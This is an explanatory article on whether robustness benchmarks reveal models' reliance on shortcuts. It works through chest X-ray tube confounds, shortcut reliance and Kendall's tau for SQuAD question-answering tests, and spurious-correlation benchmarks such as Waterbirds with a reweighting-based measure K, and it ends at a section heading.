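# Judging whether a benchmark tests robustness when its shortcuts are unknown

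## What a robustness benchmark is meant to show

A robustness benchmark is meant to show whether a machine learning model keeps working when conditions change. Such tests are needed largely because models can rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in some data but are not part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on a cow at the beach. Researchers usually look for such failures by testing on data from a different source, where they expect the cue to stop working. Sometimes the cue still works in the new data, so models that rely on it score well and the scores don't reveal the problem.

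### A collapsed lung and the tube that treats it

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube into the chest. The tube shows up on later X-rays, so a hospital archive will hold many images of collapsed lungs that also show a tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on one such public archive of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no tube.

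The team then labelled which test images showed a tube and scored the model separately on patients with and without one. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a tube, the overall figure mostly reflected how well the model did on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

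Held-out images from the same archive did not expose this model, at least while everyone looked at the overall score, and images from another hospital might not have done so either. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on one archive and tested them on that archive and a second one, changing only which collapsed lungs went into the test. On the first archive, the AUC was 0.81 when half of the collapsed lungs had tubes and 0.77 when none did. On the second, it was 0.66 when none had tubes and 0.81 when all did. Someone given only that last test set would have seen the same score as on the first archive's half-tube test and concluded that the model generalizes well.

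Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, also varied the images without a collapsed lung. Among their 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital, 74.9% of the one-sided collapses had a tube, against 12.7% of the controls. One of their algorithms, trained on public images from elsewhere, reached an AUC of up to 0.856 when every collapsed lung in the test had a tube and no control did. On the same task, with X-rays from the same hospital, the same algorithm could not distinguish the two classes at all when every control had a tube and no collapsed lung did.

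Newer models have the same weakness. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a tube and most of the other images had none. A standard network scored an AUC of 0.995 on test images where tube and diagnosis agreed. Where they conflicted, it scored 0.23, which is well below guessing and means it ranked most conflicting pairs backwards. Classifiers on top of two pretrained medical image models did better on the conflicting images, at roughly 0.57 and 0.64, but these scores were still far below the roughly 0.9 they reached when tube and diagnosis agreed. The test set had only 100 images and the training mix was artificial, so I would not read these gaps as estimates of what happens in clinics.

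To show that the model relies on the tube, a test needs cases in which the tube doesn't predict the diagnosis. These may come from a new hospital or from a careful selection of cases in the old archive.

 

### The terms

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting each input into core features, whose relation to the label is the same in training and test data, and spurious features, whose relation to the label changes. Both definitions depend on the test, which is a problem when the test itself is in doubt. If every collapsed lung in the test set has a tube, as in training, the tube does not count as spurious under the formal definition. It is safer to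 call the tube a shortcut because it is not part of the disease, whatever its relation to the label in a particular test set.

An in-distribution (ID) test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples of the same task from a different source or under changed conditions.

Shortcut reliance is how much a model's accuracy falls on examples where a given shortcut does not lead to the right answer. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measure it for models that answer questions about a text. They divide the ID test into questions the shortcut solves and questions it doesn't, then calculate the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has lost a third of its accuracy, so its reliance is 33%.

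Benchmark quality here means how well a benchmark's ranking of models agrees with their ranking from least to most reliant on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues measure this agreement with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from -1 for reversed rankings, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical rankings. Some of the OOD sets they examined agree less well with the reliance ranking than a plain ID test does.

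*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. The chest X-rays show why it makes sense to include the metric. The overall AUC hid the problem, which became visible on the same test images once the radiologist's labels allowed a separate score for patients without tubes.

### Difficulty, difference and diagnostic value

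People easily confuse three questions about a test: whether it is hard, whether its data differ from the training data, and whether it ranks models by their reliance on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution (OOD) test should have a clear shift in the data, a well-defined intended solution, and low scores from most current models. These are reasonable criteria for choosing a test, but a test can meet all three and still let models use the shortcut.

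Small lung collapses are hard to see, with or without a chest tube. Rueckel and colleagues' best algorithm had an AUC of 0.877 over all one-sided collapses and 0.966 over those where the gap between lung and chest wall exceeded 2 cm. A test made up of small collapses, each with a tube beside it, would be difficult for a model that relies on the lung's appearance but much less difficult for one that relies on tubes.

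Low scores also don't show which of two benchmarks to trust. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* compares published results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the shortcut, and NICO++, which shows objects in varied contexts. The metric is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A group is the examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Methods average 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, so NICO++ is much harder. The two sets of results are also negatively correlated, meaning that methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. At least one of the rankings must therefore be a poor guide to robustness in general, but the averages don't show which.

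Test data that differ from the training data may still reveal little about robustness. In WILDS-FMOW, a benchmark of satellite images, the test images were taken several years after the training images. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that this change does not reverse the correlations a model could exploit in training. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that popular out-of-distribution benchmarks commonly lack the shifts that would hurt a model using a shortcut.

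A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Counting white pixels would also have solved the training data, because the moons were smaller. A test that varied only the size of the shapes would use new data and defeat a pixel-counting model, but the network that learned positions would still pass. New test data can therefore expose a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut relies on.

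### Two models and one shortcut

A small constructed example puts numbers on this. The figures are arithmetic from the normal distribution, not results from any published experiment.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two features. One feature belongs to the task (such as the visible edge of the collapsed lung) and the other is a shortcut (the tube). Both features average +1 in one class and -1 in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Model A predicts the class from the sign of the task feature alone. Model B predicts it from the sign of the two features' sum.

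Model A is right whenever the noise does not push the task feature across zero, which happens with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Model B's signal is 2, and its noise has standard deviation √2 because it is the sum of two independent parts, so its ID accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%. If a test keeps a fraction k of the shortcut's strength and leaves the task feature alone, model A's accuracy does not change, while model B's signal becomes 1 + k and its accuracy becomes Φ((1 + k)/√2).

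| Test | Shortcut strength k | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% | B |
| Shortcut at half strength | 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% | B |
| Break-even point | 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% | tie |
| Shortcut removed | 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% | A |
| Shortcut reversed | -1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | A |

The two models tie when (1 + k)/√2 = 1, or k = √2 - 1 ≈ 0.41. B wins as long as more than about 41% of the shortcut's strength remains. The half-strength test is the misleading one, because B still wins even though the test data differ from the training data, the shortcut is weaker, and B loses more than six points.

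By the measure of reliance defined above, model A clearly relies less on the shortcut than model B. On ID examples, B is right 96.8% of the time where the shortcut points to the correct class and 67.3% where it points to the wrong class, a relative drop of about 31%. A scores 84.1% on both kinds of example, a drop of zero. With only two models, Kendall's tau must be -1 or 1 (ties aside), and it is -1 for every test above the break-even point and 1 for every test below it.

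*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition: an OOD task is a reliable proxy when it reverses the non-causal correlations or sufficiently reduces their signal relative to the noise. The less a model relies on the shortcut, the more of the shortcut a test has to remove to rank the models correctly. The 41% figure holds only for a model that weights both features equally. A model that gives the shortcut half the weight of the task feature still beats A whenever more than about 24% of the shortcut's strength remains.

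The same example can be made harder for both models by halving the task feature and leaving the shortcut at full strength. Model A then drops to 69.1% and B to 85.6%, and B's lead grows from 8 points to more than 16. B's score is the same as on the half-strength test, where the shortcut was the weaker feature, so we can't tell from that score alone which feature is the shortcut. We could also add a third feature, such as the brightness of the scan, and change it completely. If neither model uses it, both scores stay the same, even if a computer could easily tell the new images from the old.

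B still makes fewer mistakes than A where the tubes keep their relation to the diagnosis. The reason to prefer A is that this relation may fail, as it does for patients who have not yet been treated.

### What the tester knows

In the example, the shortcut is known and its strength can be set at will. Real test sets rarely come with that information, and for the chest X-rays it emerged in three stages. At first nobody had listed the tube as a cue, and a tester would have had only images, diagnoses and model scores. After the radiologist noticed the pattern, the shortcut was known, but not which images contained a tube. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues then had two students look through X-rays until they had found 300 cases of collapsed lung with a tube, and Kina and Petersen used labels from that work to train a separate tube detector for the rest of the archive. A tester needs such labels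 to sort the examples into groups and score each group separately.

Once a shortcut has been named, a program can sometimes label the examples that contain it, for instance by checking whether a question shares words with the sentence that answers it. Other shortcuts need an expert, such as a radiologist, to label the examples. Some of the available checks on a benchmark require a list of named shortcuts, some require examples labelled by group, and some require neither.

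## Scoring a test set against shortcuts already known

When a tester can name the shortcuts in a dataset and a program can identify which examples each one solves, the tester can check a benchmark directly by comparing its ranking of models with their ranking by shortcut reliance. Štefánik and colleagues did this for question answering, where earlier researchers had documented an unusually large number of shortcuts.

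Their models all do extractive question answering: the model gets a passage and a question, and picks out the words in the passage that answer it. The default training data for such models is SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, so SQuAD serves as the ID data. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose models trained on SQuAD. The study has ten: five of the thirty most downloaded on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and five that the team trained itself.
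2. For each known shortcut, split SQuAD's validation set of held-out questions and compute each model's reliance, the relative drop in accuracy defined earlier. An answer counts as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly.
3. Rank the models from the smallest drop to the largest, for each shortcut and for all of them together.
4. Rank the same models by their accuracy on each test set, and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau.

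### How the split works

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method behind step 2. A program first gives each question a number, such as how many words lie between the answer and the nearest word that also appears in the question. It then splits the questions into two groups at the cut-off where the model's accuracy differs most between them. For BERT-Base, a small and fairly old language model, the best cut-off for this distance was 7 words, which put 1,651 of SQuAD's 10,570 validation questions in the group where the model did worse.

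Accuracy on any two groups of questions will differ a little by chance, so the method reports a cautious estimate of the gap. It draws 800 questions from each group 100 times, which gives a range of accuracies for each. It then subtracts the top of the worse group's range from the bottom of the better group's range, and counts the gap as zero if the ranges overlap.

This caution hides small gaps. By the usual formula for sampling error, the accuracy of a model that answers about 85% of questions correctly has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way, so a true gap of 5 points would come out near zero. The reliance figures below are minimum drops, so a figure near zero does not mean the model ignores the cue.

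A gap can also appear without any reliance on a shortcut, because some questions are harder for everyone. Mikula and colleagues checked for this by measuring the same gaps for the people who had annotated SQuAD. When they split the questions by answer length, the human gap was 13.6 points, larger than the 10.9 points of RoBERTa-Large, one of the stronger models they tested. They attribute the human gap to the difficulty of saying exactly where a long answer begins and ends. When they split the questions by the distance between the answer and the question's words, the gap was only 0.3 points for people but 4.8 for RoBERTa-Large, which looks much more like reliance on a shortcut.

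A model can shrink its gap by getting worse at the easier questions. LearnedMixin, a training method meant to remove shortcuts, cut BERT-Base's answer-length gap from 12.5 points to 0.9. Accuracy on the harder group rose only from 69.0% to 70.4%, so most of the change came from lower accuracy on the easier group. For this reason, Mikula and colleagues report accuracy on the harder group next to every gap.

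When a task has a fixed set of labels, a tester can look for a more specific sign that a model relies on a cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, takes texts in which the cue points to the wrong label and tests whether the model predicts that label more often than it does for texts without the cue.

### The five shortcuts

The sample questions in this table are invented. The last column gives the lowest and highest reliance among the ten models that Štefánik and colleagues tested.

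| Shortcut | What the model assumes | A question it solves | A question it doesn't solve | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-word distance | The answer is close to words from the question | "Who designed the lighthouse?", where the passage has "designed by Anna Reyes" | The same question, where a long description separates the lighthouse from her name | 4.1% to 11.6% |
| Entity match | The answer is the first name of the right type | "Who founded the school?", where the founder is the first person in the passage | The same question, where the passage names a mayor before the founder | 1.1% to 3.7% |
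| Keyword match | The answer repeats a rare word from the question | "What is the Avon Gorge named after?" (the River Avon) | "What is the Slate Gorge named after?" (the rock in its walls) | 0.2% to 3.6% |
| Shared words | The right passage repeats the question's wording | "When did the storm damage the harbour wall?", where the passage has "the storm damaged the harbour wall in 1902" | "When did bad weather wreck the breakwater?", about the same passage | 0.1% to 1.5% |
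| Answer length | The answer is only a few words long | "When did the mill close?" (1931) | "Why did the mill close?" (because cheaper cloth was arriving by sea) | 10.2% to 16.8% |

Earlier work had identified seven shortcuts for this task, but most of the ten models relied significantly on only these five.

For some shortcuts, the program measures something slightly different from the assumption it is meant to capture. Štefánik and colleagues describe the shared-words shortcut as the belief that a correct answer contains words from the question, but the procedure they took from Mikula and colleagues counts the words that the question shares with the whole passage. For entity match, the program counts the names of the right type in the passage and doesn't check which comes first. A tester who builds a list of shortcuts should therefore read the code as well as the shortcuts' names.

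### How well each test ranks the models

Besides the ID test, the study covers five OOD sets that earlier researchers had used to judge robustness. TriviaQA has trivia questions, NewsQA has questions about news articles, and NaturalQuestions has queries people typed into a search engine. SearchQA takes its passages from search results. AdversarialQA has questions that annotators wrote to fool a model. The table shows the tau between each test's ranking and the ranking by reliance, for each of the five shortcuts and for all five together.

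| Test | Question-word distance | Entity match | Keyword match | Shared words | Answer length | All five shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.13 | 0.27 | -0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
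| NaturalQuestions | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | -0.47 | 0.09 |

The published paper's chart of correlations gives a tau of 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA, but a later table that is supposed to repeat the chart gives 0.87 and 0.78. Recomputing tau from the model rankings in the paper yields 0.81 and 0.76, so the chart appears to be right.

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are much worse than the plain ID test (held-out SQuAD questions) for comparing the robustness of these models.

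The other three OOD tests' lead over the ID test is much less secure. Ten models make 45 pairs. Ties aside, TriviaQA puts 4 of these pairs in the wrong order, AdversarialQA and NewsQA 5 each, the ID test 6, SearchQA 16 and NaturalQuestions 20. The best OOD test is therefore ahead of the ID test by only two pairs, though Štefánik and colleagues write that some OOD tests track reliance much better than the ID test does. With only ten models, two unrelated rankings will give a tau above 0.25 or below -0.25 about a third of the time, so SearchQA's 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

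The order of the four better tests also depends on how one averages the shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues average each model's five ranks. Averaging the five drops in accuracy instead would give more weight to the shortcuts with large drops. One could also leave out answer length, since people show a similar gap there. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the study.

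| Test | Average of ranks (published) | Average of drops | Average of ranks without answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

With either change, the ID test moves from fourth place to second or joint first. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions stay far behind in every column. The study therefore supports avoiding those two tests for models like these, but it gives little reason to prefer TriviaQA to held-out SQuAD questions.

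The ID test has an unfair advantage, because the team measured reliance on the same SQuAD questions that produce the ID score. A model that gets 90% of the easy group right and 80% of the hard group has a relative drop of 11%. If luck raises its score on the hard group to 85%, its ID accuracy rises and its measured reliance falls to under 6%, which improves its place in both rankings. No OOD test benefits from this, so the comparison may understate how good the OOD tests are. Measuring reliance on one half of the validation set and ID accuracy on the other would remove this advantage.

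Averaging several OOD tests doesn't clearly help either. The study's combined OOD ranking, which includes the ID score, has a tau of 0.76, lower than that of TriviaQA alone. Without the ID score, the tau is about 0.72.

### Picking the best model

Someone choosing a model to deploy cares most about the top of the ranking, where the tests differ. A large ELECTRA model has the lowest average reliance, at 3.61%, but it ranks first on only one of the five OOD tests, SearchQA, whose overall ranking is poor. A DeBERTa model with an average of 4.07% ranks first on TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, and a T5 model with an average of 4.65% ranks first on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions. On the ID test, the ELECTRA and DeBERTa models tie for first.

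Štefánik and colleagues say that choosing a model by its score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions can yield one that relies 23% more on shortcuts. The averages in their appendix imply 29%, since 4.65 is 1.29 times 3.61. The absolute difference is about one percentage point, and either relative figure makes it sound larger.

NewsQA can have a tau of 0.75 and still rank the T5 model first because tau gives every pair of models equal weight. The four models that rely least on shortcuts are ELECTRA, DeBERTa, T5 and a large RoBERTa. TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA all rank these four above the other six, which accounts for 24 of the 45 pairs.

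The top four models form six pairs, and the reliance ranking orders five of them, since T5 and DeBERTa tie. TriviaQA and NewsQA each order two of the five correctly, and AdversarialQA only one. The ID test and the two tests with the lowest tau each order three correctly. Five pairs are too few to rank the tests, but they do show that a high tau over all ten models is weak evidence that a test orders the best few correctly.

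All four leading models are large, and five of the other six are small. Larger models tend to be more accurate on most tests, and here they also tend to rely less on shortcuts. A test could therefore have a high tau because it measures general ability, even if it isn't sensitive to shortcuts. This explanation is hard to rule out because models that are more accurate on one test are often more accurate on others, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. A stricter check would use models of similar ability that differ mainly in how much they rely on shortcuts.

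The models differ in other ways too. The names of the five downloaded ones indicate that they were trained on the second version of SQuAD, which adds questions with no answer in the passage. A model that has learned to leave some questions unanswered may lose accuracy on other datasets for that reason alone.

### Shortcuts shared between training and test data

A test on new data can rank models badly if the old shortcuts still work there. To check whether they do, Štefánik and colleagues trained a large RoBERTa model on each OOD dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts, again with SQuAD's validation questions. If a model trained only on TriviaQA relies on the same cues, they were probably useful in TriviaQA as well.

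The model trained on SQuAD had an average drop of 3.17%. The drop was similar for models trained on NaturalQuestions (3.22%), NewsQA (3.09%) and AdversarialQA (2.79%), but about five times as large for those trained on TriviaQA (15.28%) and SearchQA (16.21%). Even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on three and four of the seven original shortcuts, respectively.

The two large figures need some care, because SQuAD is unfamiliar to those models and they may find parts of it difficult. In a similar experiment by Mikula and colleagues, the TriviaQA model had an answer-length gap of 43.2 points and got only 21.3% of the harder group right, so this one feature accounts for most of its high average gap. Its gaps on the other four shortcuts were smaller, between 3.9 and 5.2 points, but each was larger than the SQuAD model's. People's gaps on those four were all below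 1 point.

Their NaturalQuestions model provides clearer evidence of a shared shortcut. Its gap for entity match was 5.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the SQuAD model and 0.7 for people. A model that picks out any name of the right type would probably do fairly well on NaturalQuestions, which a robustness test should not allow.

Mikula and colleagues also found cases where a model's OOD score improved while its reliance on a shortcut grew. They trained BERT-Base with confidence regularization, a method that makes a model less confident on examples a shortcut can solve. When they used it against the question-word distance shortcut, the model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference, rose by 7.5 points. But its gap for that shortcut grew from 8.6 to 9.7 points. Someone who looked only at the NaturalQuestions score would have concluded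 that the method had worked.

The reverse happened with answer length. Showing the model more of the underrepresented group during training cut the gap from 12.5 points to 6.9, and the NaturalQuestions score fell by 5.6. This fits the tau of -0.47 between NaturalQuestions and answer length, the only strongly negative value in the study.

Training and test examples are even more likely to share a shortcut when they come from a single dataset. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes this for fake news and sarcasm detection, where text length helps predict the label. A random split puts the same pattern in both parts, so a model that relies on length also does well on the held-out examples.

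The results of Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a tester can't judge a test set by training a model on it and seeing which shortcuts the model picks up. TriviaQA has the highest tau as a test, yet training on it produces one of the two most reliant models. NaturalQuestions has the lowest tau, and a model trained on it is about as reliant as one trained on SQuAD. Across the six datasets, there is no clear relation between a dataset's tau and the reliance of a model trained on it, though six is a small number from which to rule one out.

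Štefánik and colleagues looked for other causes, including dataset size, passage length and passage format. They noticed that the two worst tests have unusual formats. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and those in NaturalQuestions contain references within the text. Models may differ in how well they handle these, which could change their ranking even without a shortcut. This is still a hypothesis, because the team did not remove the markers and test again.

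It is also somewhat unclear what the NaturalQuestions result measures. The version the paper links to has only a training split with two columns, query and answer, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Natural Questions*. An extractive model also needs a passage, and neither the paper nor the card explains how the team obtained one. The 0.09 may therefore not apply to other versions of the dataset.

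### Hiding a shortcut from the list

The published tau values allow a rough check of how well known shortcuts stand in for an unknown one. A tester can treat one of the five shortcuts as unknown, choose the test with the highest mean tau on the other four, and then look up that test's tau on the hidden shortcut. The six candidate tests include the ID test. The results below are calculated from the published tau table and are not findings of Štefánik and colleagues.

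| Hidden shortcut | Test chosen | Mean tau on the other four | Tau on the hidden shortcut | Rank among six tests | Best test for the hidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-word distance | NewsQA | 0.42 | 0.72 | 4th | AdversarialQA (0.82) |
| Entity match | SQuAD (ID) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 2nd | NewsQA (0.54) |
| Keyword match | NewsQA | 0.48 | 0.45 | 2nd | SQuAD (0.58) |
| Shared words | SQuAD (ID) | 0.54 | 0.22 | 5th | NewsQA (0.58) |
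| Answer length | NewsQA | 0.57 | 0.09 | 5th | TriviaQA (0.29) |

The known shortcuts rule out the two bad tests, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, which never come close to being chosen. They don't help choose among the other four. The chosen tests have a mean tau of 0.39 on the hidden shortcuts, compared with an average of 0.34 for picking at random from all six tests and 0.46 for picking at random from those four.

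Choosing among those four does worse than chance partly because of how the calculation works. Their means over all five shortcuts are nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.48, so the test that does badly on the hidden shortcut tends to look best on the remaining shortcuts. The calculation therefore shows only that these tests are too similar for this list to separate, not that a longer list makes the choice worse.

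The two clear failures, shared words and answer length, may also be due more to the measurements than to the tests. These are the shortcuts on which RoBERTa-Large showed no larger gap than people did. For shared words, all ten models have a reliance between 0.06% and 1.53%, so their ranking depends on tiny differences, some of which are probably noise. Failing to reproduce such a ranking doesn't necessarily mean that a test has missed something.

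In other respects the exercise is too easy. All five shortcuts concern how the words of a question, a passage and an answer relate to each other, and the team measured them all on the same ten models and the same SQuAD questions. A shortcut that nobody has thought of could be quite different, such as a habit of the annotators that no word count would detect, and a test that does well on all five could still miss it.

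Most tasks have even fewer known shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues found only three for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and one for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. With a single known shortcut, a tester can check whether a benchmark exposes that weakness, but has no second shortcut for testing whether the result carries over.

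## Checking a benchmark built around a named shortcut

Many robustness benchmarks for classifiers are built around a single shortcut chosen in advance. Each example has a label for the shortcut's value, so anyone can score a model separately on the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### How Waterbirds works

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and each kind appears on both water and land, which makes four groups. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

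The team trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to minimise its average error. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. They also found gaps on two existing datasets. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs and the shortcut is gender, the average was 94.8% and the worst group 41.1%. On MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset where the shortcut is words such as "never" that often appear in contradictions, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

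Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how long and how strictly a model is trained. When the team stopped standard training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. Under the same conditions, group DRO, which minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average, reached 86.0% on the worst group. A large improvement over standard training can therefore be largely due to a weak baseline.

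Waterbirds and CelebA are still used regularly, for instance in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). They suit models trained on their skewed training sets. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models on Waterbirds without training them on it, and still found clear gaps between matching and conflicting backgrounds. But it warns that such models may make mistakes because the pasted images look unnatural rather than because of the shortcut.

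### Three requirements

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun propose three requirements for benchmarks of this kind:

- **Failure:** a model with standard training does worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for a better method to fix.
- **Separation:** different training methods get different worst-group accuracies. Otherwise the benchmark cannot rank them.
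- **Agreement:** the benchmark ranks methods much as other benchmarks of similar difficulty do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The agreement requirement comes from the study of measurement, where it is called convergent validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies it to 56 AI benchmarks.

Bell and colleagues test for failure by measuring how much a standard model's accuracy varies across groups, and for separation by measuring how much worst-group accuracy varies across 22 training methods. Both measures are standard deviations, which the table gives in percentage points. The last two columns, K and the agreement slope, are for the agreement requirement.

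| Benchmark | Labelled shortcut | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | K | Agreement slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Urban or rural background | 15.6 | 11.0 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Gender | 23.6 | 13.9 | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Patient's race and gender | 31.5 | 22.9 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
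| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Group the comment is about | 19.4 | 8.1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Indoor or outdoor scene | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (nine kinds of object) | None | 0.7 | 2.2 | -0.01 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Asia or Europe | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.22 | -0.01 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 10.8 | 10.9 | -0.15 | -0.04 |

ImageNetBG does badly on every measure, and Bell and colleagues conclude that it fails all three requirements. Its creators meant it to test reliance on backgrounds, but the version in the study has no background labels, so the groups are the nine classes. The spread of 0.7 points shows that a standard model does about equally well on all nine classes, but the model could still rely on backgrounds. The same images might pass if they had background labels.

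Animals vs. Plants is a useful control because the team built it so that the shortcut would be useless, and a simple classifier could not tell from the photographs which continent they came from. Yet it passes the tests for failure and separation, and its spread across methods is the same as MetaShift's. As with the answer-length gap on SQuAD, unequal scores may reflect difficulty rather than reliance on the shortcut.

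A benchmark can also become less useful for comparing methods over time. *Spawrious* notes that group DRO already reaches 90.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and that balancing the classes alone removes most of the difficulty of both Waterbirds and CelebA. Some of the progress on these benchmarks may therefore come from handling rare classes better.

### Measuring the shortcut's effect with K

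Testing for agreement requires first deciding which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues compare them by how much harder the shortcut makes the task. This depends on how strongly the shortcut is associated with the label, how easily a model can learn the shortcut, and how easily it can learn the task itself. Mutual information, a common measure of how much one variable reveals about another, measures only the first of these. It would be just as high if every background in Waterbirds were replaced by noise but the background labels stayed the same, even though no model could use the background.

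Their alternative, K, compares two models with the same architecture. One gets standard training. The other gets the same training with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that all groups count equally. In Waterbirds, the weight is the 4,795 training images divided by the size of the group, or about 86 for a waterbird on land. Then

K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, standard model) ],

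where the images and their correct labels come from the worst group in the test set. The probability of all the labels together is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct label.

Take four invented test images of waterbirds on land:

| Image | Standard model's probability of "waterbird" | Reweighted model's probability | Ratio | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
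| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4 | 1.39 |

The ratios multiply to 24, and the log of 24 is 3.18, or 0.79 per image. The published values are probably averages per image too, because they are so small for groups of hundreds of images. If so, and if the logs are natural, a K of 1.32 means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that the standard model does. A K of zero means reweighting makes no difference on the worst group, and a negative K means it makes things worse.

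K also depends on how confident the models are. If the standard model gave the fourth image a probability of 0.006 instead of 0.15, it would still misclassify the same three images, but K would double to 1.60 per image. Two benchmarks can therefore have the same accuracy gap but quite different values of K.

Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of the datasets, and it changed as one would want from a measure of the shortcut's effect. K rose as they strengthened the link between shortcut and label in Waterbirds and CelebA. It fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey, because a model could no longer use the backgrounds. Background noise did not lower K in a version where background and bird were already unrelated. Adding noise to the birds raised K, because the background became the easier cue.

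As another check, the team made Citybirds with the same program as Waterbirds and the same number of images per group, but pasted the birds onto streets and farmland. Both benchmarks have a K of 1.32. Computing K with group DRO instead of reweighting also gave nearly the same results across all the datasets and their altered versions, with a correlation of 0.97.

### Which benchmarks agree

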